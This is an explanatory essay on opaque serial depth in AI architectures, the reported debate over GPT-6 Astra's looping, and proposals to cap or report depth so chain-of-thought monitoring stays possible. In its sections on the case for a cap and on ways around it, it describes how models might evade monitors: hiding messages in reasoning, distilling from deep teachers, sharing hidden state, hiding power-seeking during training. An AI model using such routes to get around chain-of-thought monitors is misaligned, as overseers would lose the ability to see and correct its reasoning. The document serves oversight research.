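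In a looped transformer, the hidden computation for a token ends when the model outputs that token. Other designs carry hidden states from one token to the next, so the chain of hidden computation grows with the text.

A classic recurrent network gains serial depth with every token, but some recurrent designs gain much less. Mamba, a more recent design, usually runs one token at a time, but its updates are simple enough for a circuit to combine in parallel. Sheffield and colleagues therefore assign it only moderately more serial depth than a transformer.

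*Continuous latent reasoning* has a larger effect. In Meta's COCONUT, the model feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input, without choosing a token. Every reasoning step therefore runs the whole network on something that people can't read directly. If the 60-layer network from the earlier example reasoned this way for 1,000 steps, its depth would be 5.16 million. No open model with written reasoning has exceeded 17,000, which is about 300 times smaller. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether researchers could learn to read such states. If they could, the depth count would fall.

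*Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes a design that still writes a token at every step, but forms the next input by combining that token with the final hidden state from the previous step. The hidden state supplies the content, while the token only scales it up or down. With a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, one token can carry at most 18 bits, while a hidden state of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each can hold up to 131,072 bits. A person monitoring this model would see a complete chain of thought, but the hidden state also carries information from step to step, so the opaque depth grows with every token.

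To keep training fast, the designers run the network over the whole text several times and feed each pass the hidden states from the one before. Training with $k$ passes therefore covers chains of only about $k$ steps, while the chain at run time can be as long as the reply. A model may not make good use of a chain much longer than those it trained on.

Evidence of this design's benefits is still limited. According to Raschka, a base model with 1 billion weights wrote shorter reasoning on a set of math problems and was at least as accurate as before. The shortening disappeared after the model was trained to follow instructions. The researchers didn't test whether adding ordinary layers would have shortened the reasoning as much. A follow-up design in *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) returns the final state and the outputs of individual parts of the layers.

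The table shows how these designs change the longest hidden path in a 60-layer network that uses 1,000 tokens or hidden steps on a problem. Path lengths are in layers, not gates, and exclude the prompt.

| Design | What carries hidden information forward | Longest hidden path |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Nothing beyond each written token | 60 layers |
| Looped transformer, four loops | Repeated layers, until the token is written | 240 layers |
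| Classic recurrent network | A state passed along within each layer | About 1,060 layers |
| Continuous latent reasoning | The final hidden state, in place of a token | 60,000 layers |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | The final hidden state, alongside each token | 60,000 layers |

*Text diffusion* models, which draft a whole passage and then revise it in several rounds, can have low or high serial depth. If only tokens pass from one round to the next, the depth is that of a single round. Google's DiffusionGemma also passes on hidden states, so Sheffield and colleagues rate its depth as high. Researchers at Google DeepMind argue that they can often work out what those states represent, but Sheffield and colleagues expect this to get harder as models grow.

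Memory can have the same effect over a longer period. If an oracle stores activations after one question and reads them back for the next, each answer can build on hidden work from all the earlier ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that neither the number of layers nor the length of the text then limits the serial depth. The oracle would still answer one question at a time and stop, but it would again have a loop, running through activations that people can't read. Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI avoids this by carrying nothing over between queries.

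### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the news outlet The Information reported that the model used "recurrent depth", another name for looping. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) attributes the claim to an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning that a model does in hidden states instead of words.

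Ryan Greenblatt, one of Sheffield's co-authors, wrote that if the report was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Fortune's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who thought the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts in the article worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the method and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organization, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide technical standard.

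Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the computational depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He added that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but for reasons other than changes in architecture. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. In his statement, which Raschka quotes at length, Pachocki neither confirmed nor denied looping. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to the statement.

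If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra doesn't reason through long chains of hidden states as COCONUT does. But the figure is consistent with different designs, since running 60 layers twice gives the same depth as running 120 layers once. OpenAI has kept GPT-4's design secret, so outsiders can't work out Astra's actual depth from the multiple. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's later models may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors. If depth grew 1.22 times a year, an increase that large would take roughly three and a half to five and a half years. Pachocki didn't say whether Astra could run with more loops than OpenAI currently uses.

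Raschka explains that a looped model can still write out a chain of thought, and that the loops only add computation before each token. Some of the alarm rested on a misunderstanding of this, such as Kahn's claim that a looped model's only readable output is its final answer. Raschka thinks Astra probably uses looping but doubts that it does much to hide the model's reasoning. OpenAI has hidden most of its models' reasoning from users since o1, so any change would mainly affect the company's own monitoring.

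Raschka also argues that a more capable model may write less simply because it makes fewer mistakes. GPT-5.6 Luna used 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar results, and he doubts that anyone considers Sol much less interpretable because it wrote less. This is a good reason not to treat short reasoning as proof of hidden reasoning, but it doesn't address the concern about capacity, because a deeper model could leave more of its reasoning unwritten whether or not it does so now.

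OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, but the cause is not established.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. The announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, has no section on architecture. Pachocki's figure applied to the models OpenAI had in September, so it can't show whether Astra is deeper.

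## Whether a cap on serial depth would make tools and oracles safer

One response to looped and latent-reasoning designs is to limit them. For a tool or an oracle, developers would fix, before training, the longest chain of hidden computation allowed between one readable point and the next. If one run through the layers has depth $D$, the network loops $R$ times per token, and it takes $K$ hidden steps before it writes anything readable, the rule is roughly

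$$D\times R\times K\le D_{\max}.$$

An ordinary transformer has $R=K=1$. For the 60-layer network in the previous section, $D$ is 5,160. Suppose the cap is 17,000, which is about as deep as any open model with written reasoning. The network could then loop three times per token (15,480) but not four (20,640).

The formula leaves out other ways to carry hidden state forward, so the rule would have to name them. For example, any memory kept between questions would have to be text, not stored activations. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* also counts weight updates a model makes while answering, because they can store hidden results. It mentions a looped transformer variant in which layers at different depths share their stored attention data. Depth in that variant grows with the length of the text, so a limit on loops alone would not cap it.

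### The case for a cap

Some planning problems probably can't be solved by a shallow computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's result on Markov decision processes and infer that a network of limited depth would have trouble doing much planning in a single pass. If so, a system that answers in one pass couldn't make a long plan that was new to it, and a system with a chain of thought would have to write down part of such a plan.

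Sheffield and colleagues apply this argument to particular dangers, such as a model that sets up an unauthorized deployment inside its own company, or one that behaves well in training to gain power later. They accept that a model can consider many strategies in parallel, but expect it would eventually have to develop and revise one of them step by step. They also accept that some harmful actions need little hidden reasoning.

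Some experiments support relying on written reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe tests on tasks that models could do well only with a chain of thought. Researchers searched for prompts that would let the models evade a monitor and still succeed. The models struggled, though Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that training a model to evade the monitor would eventually work. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors that read the chain of thought do better than those that see only a model's actions. An oracle takes no actions, so its monitor would have little to check besides the reasoning and the answer.

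The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has endorsed a weaker version of the idea. Its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers prefer, all else equal, architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning, until interpretability methods provide similar insight, but it sets no numerical limit on serial depth.

### Checking and reporting depth

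An inspector could check most of this before training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' calculator needs only the code for the architecture. Sheffield and colleagues would also look at the training recipe and the planned deployment settings. These settings are the hardest part to enforce, since an operator may be able to raise the number of loops later.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to report their models' serial depth, not to limit it. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes the company never releases. Redwood Research wants prototypes included partly because a company can abandon an architecture more easily early in its development. Each company would publish the greatest depth of any model in significant use and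 the depth of the models its staff use most, preferably as multiples of an open model's depth.

Outside evaluators would verify the figures. They might not need to see the secret architecture if they could interview employees and employees could report false claims to them. Companies would also test regularly, perhaps every six months, whether their models can be made to reason without showing it, and let outsiders examine the unredacted results. Each company would publish a policy on how it trades performance against monitorability, and disclose roughly how much research it devotes to designs with more hidden reasoning.

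According to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), the EU's code of practice turns an earlier request that developers report on monitorability into a filing to the EU's AI Office. Developers could include a figure for serial depth in the same filing.

### One question in three settings

Suppose a city asks an oracle whether to close Elm Street or Oak Street for repairs. The question lists the city's 60 roads and which road takes the overflow traffic from each. One of the two closures would jam the road outside the hospital after twelve diversions, and the other is harmless, so the oracle only has to trace the traffic from Elm Street. Suppose also that the cap allows five rounds of look-ups per pass, and the network follows one diversion per round.

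In a single pass, the network can trace the traffic through five diversions, and its predictions beyond that are guesses. This limit prevents an honest oracle from warning the city, but it would also prevent a malicious one from working out which closure would block the ambulances.

Suppose that during training a teacher, either a search program or a much deeper network, traces the traffic from every road in this city, and the oracle learns the results. The oracle needs to store only one fact for each of the 60 roads, and it answers with a single look-up. Its layers and measured depth are unchanged, but its answer now depends on all twelve diversions. If the teacher always recommended the harmful closure, the oracle will too. The cap makes a difference only when the map changes. If a new bridge alters the seventh diversion, the stored answer may be wrong, and the oracle can't retrace the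 route in one pass.

With a written chain of thought, the first pass can write down the road reached after five diversions, the second can write the road reached after ten, and the third can finish. If a problem takes $n$ steps in sequence and each pass can do $k$ of them, the model has to write down at least

$$\lceil n/k\rceil-1$$

intermediate results. Here that is two. If each pass could do six steps it would be one, and at twelve steps the model could answer without writing anything first.

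| Setting | Diversions behind the answer | What the cap limits |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 5 | How far the system can work out something new |
| One pass by a distilled student | 12, traced during training | How well it can adjust when the map changes |
| Written chain of thought | 12, traced over three passes | How many steps it can take between written results |

Two road names also record little of the reasoning behind them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a readable point in a computation is only a snapshot of it, although a chain of thought often explains the reasoning as well.

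### Ways around the cap

The one-pass oracle failed because it followed one diversion per round. With the doubling method from complexity theory, it would cover 16 diversions in four rounds and find the answer with a round to spare. All 60 roads are in the question, so it would have enough working space. A cap on arithmetic depth therefore doesn't set a fixed limit on planning steps. Training doesn't always produce such methods, but a good mixture of problems makes them more likely.

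A network can also compare many short plans in parallel. For example, to find the most persuasive of a thousand answers, it may need to predict only the reader's immediate reaction to each. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose a measure that allows vast parallel computation because they wanted to isolate serial computation. Sheffield and colleagues limit circuit size, but their limit of $10^{26}$ gates is far more than current models need.

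They suggest tracking a second quantity, the total computation done by any group of models that communicate through something other than readable text. This would distinguish a single model from a swarm that shares hidden states. Redwood Research warns that models could communicate in a worrying way by sharing parts of their stored attention data, with only a small increase in depth. But total hidden computation already grows much faster than depth as developers build larger models, so a strict cap on it would also stop ordinary scaling. A ban on hidden communication between models would be more practical.

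A cap on serial depth would not limit computation done during training, because Sheffield and colleagues exclude the training process from the system whose depth they measure. Gradually removing written reasoning steps during training, as Deng and colleagues do, leaves a model's depth unchanged by this measure, so a developer could move more and more reasoning out of the text without getting closer to the cap. Ruoss and colleagues' chess networks likewise have the same depth whether they learn from Stockfish's searches or from random moves.

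A developer could also train a model far deeper than the cap, keep it in the laboratory and release a shallow student. Under Sheffield and colleagues' definition, the developer couldn't report the student's depth as the teacher's, because a shallower network that only matches a model's benchmark scores doesn't count as the same computation. But the student itself would still comply with the cap, and Sheffield and colleagues warn that it might acquire abilities it couldn't have learned by itself, or couldn't have learned while people were monitoring its outputs. They are most concerned that it might learn to hide messages in a chain of thought.

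They therefore suggest that companies disclose whether and how they distill from models with high opaque depth. Evaluators would then know which students to examine more closely, though disclosure wouldn't limit what a student had learned. A stricter rule could apply the cap to every teacher too. It would need an exception for programs like Stockfish, whose searches are very long but whose steps programmers can inspect.

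People can also get around the cap by asking more questions. A city official could ask the one-pass oracle where the traffic goes after five diversions, ask again from that point, and have the answer after the third question. Sheffield and colleagues don't count people or software tools as part of the AI system, and they don't count text notes or text messages between models toward its depth. This makes sense if the aim is to keep reasoning visible, because every intermediate result is written as text. But the oracle and its user can still assemble a plan of any length, and if a program asks the follow-up questions automatically, the system has an agent loop again. A cap would therefore have to be added to a ban on such programs.

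The words might also carry a hidden message from one call to the next. One test is to have another system reword the reasoning after each step and check whether the model still performs as well. The rewording could replace an unexplained 20-digit number with a random one. Sheffield and colleagues think companies should measure this, but doing so constantly in deployed systems would be expensive. A model that hid messages only on rare, important occasions could still pass the test.

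### Lost capability and the missing threshold

A cap would prevent an honest oracle from giving the hospital warning in one pass, so it would often have to write out its reasoning. Each token requires another pass, which takes time and money. Some of the extra reasoning would improve oversight, since *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. But users who need immediate answers would lose some capability.

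Developers who rejected the cap could keep the savings from looping, which would pressure their competitors to reject it too. A voluntary cap would be most likely to break down if deeper hidden reasoning became much more useful than it is now.

Where to set the cap is also unclear, because there is no known depth at which danger begins. The figure of 17,000 only describes existing models. Depth has grown slowly so far, which is a reason to be cautious about sudden increases, but this doesn't show that the current depth is safe or that twice that depth is dangerous. Sycophancy and other habits learned from rewards need hardly any planning at run time, so a cap low enough to prevent them would probably make the system useless.

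A cap based on a single number would also need exceptions, such as one for the rescaling procedure that inflates DeepSeek-V4-Pro's depth. Sheffield and colleagues think a company could justify leaving such a procedure out of the depth count by disclosing only how much computation and how many learned weights it uses. Evaluators would have to judge less obvious cases individually, so the cap would be less objective than it looks from the formula.

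### Should developers limit something else?

Hidden reasoning can improve without an increase in depth. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models reason better without a chain of thought when they have lower *perplexity* (predict text more accurately) after pretraining. Some changes in architecture also improve this reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can also make models better at controlling what their chains of thought contain. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects more evidence about perplexity and urges every frontier lab to publish how perplexity relates to unwritten reasoning in its own models. In the traffic example, better pretraining could let a network of the same depth trace more diversions in one pass.

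OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed limits based partly on perplexity. Labs would commit not to cross each limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the proposal on behalf of Anthropic but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on perplexity, which doesn't reflect what models learn later from reinforcement learning, such as how to solve science problems and write code.

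In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among open reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on an index of general capability still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. A cap on serial depth would probably slow progress even less, because developers could still improve both pretraining and later training at a fixed depth.

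A more direct alternative is to test whether a model can evade its monitors. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* proposes that labs use a model internally only if it fails to complete sophisticated sabotage tasks without being caught, even after evaluators have tried hard to bring out its abilities. The monitor could use whatever interpretability methods the lab uses in practice. If the model succeeds, the lab could improve its monitoring or undo the change that made the model harder to monitor. On this view, architecture matters only because it affects whether a model can evade its monitors.

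A reply on the same page defends limits on architecture because they settle the question before anyone has paid for a training run. Once a model exists, its developers have strong incentives to argue that a test it failed was unfair or that a little more training has fixed the problem. Such tests also cover only the kinds of misbehavior that evaluators think to look for. A new architecture might make no immediate difference but speed up the growth of hidden reasoning over several generations of models, and by the time anyone noticed, the company might depend on that architecture. The original proposal's defender answers that it is easier to get a design removed from the next model once there is evidence of harm.

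Adopting both commitments, as the reply suggests, seems the better course for tools and oracles. A limit on depth can rule out long hidden computation before training, but the distilled student that recommends the wrong road would still meet it. Evaluators would have to catch that student by checking its recommendations against routes they had traced themselves.
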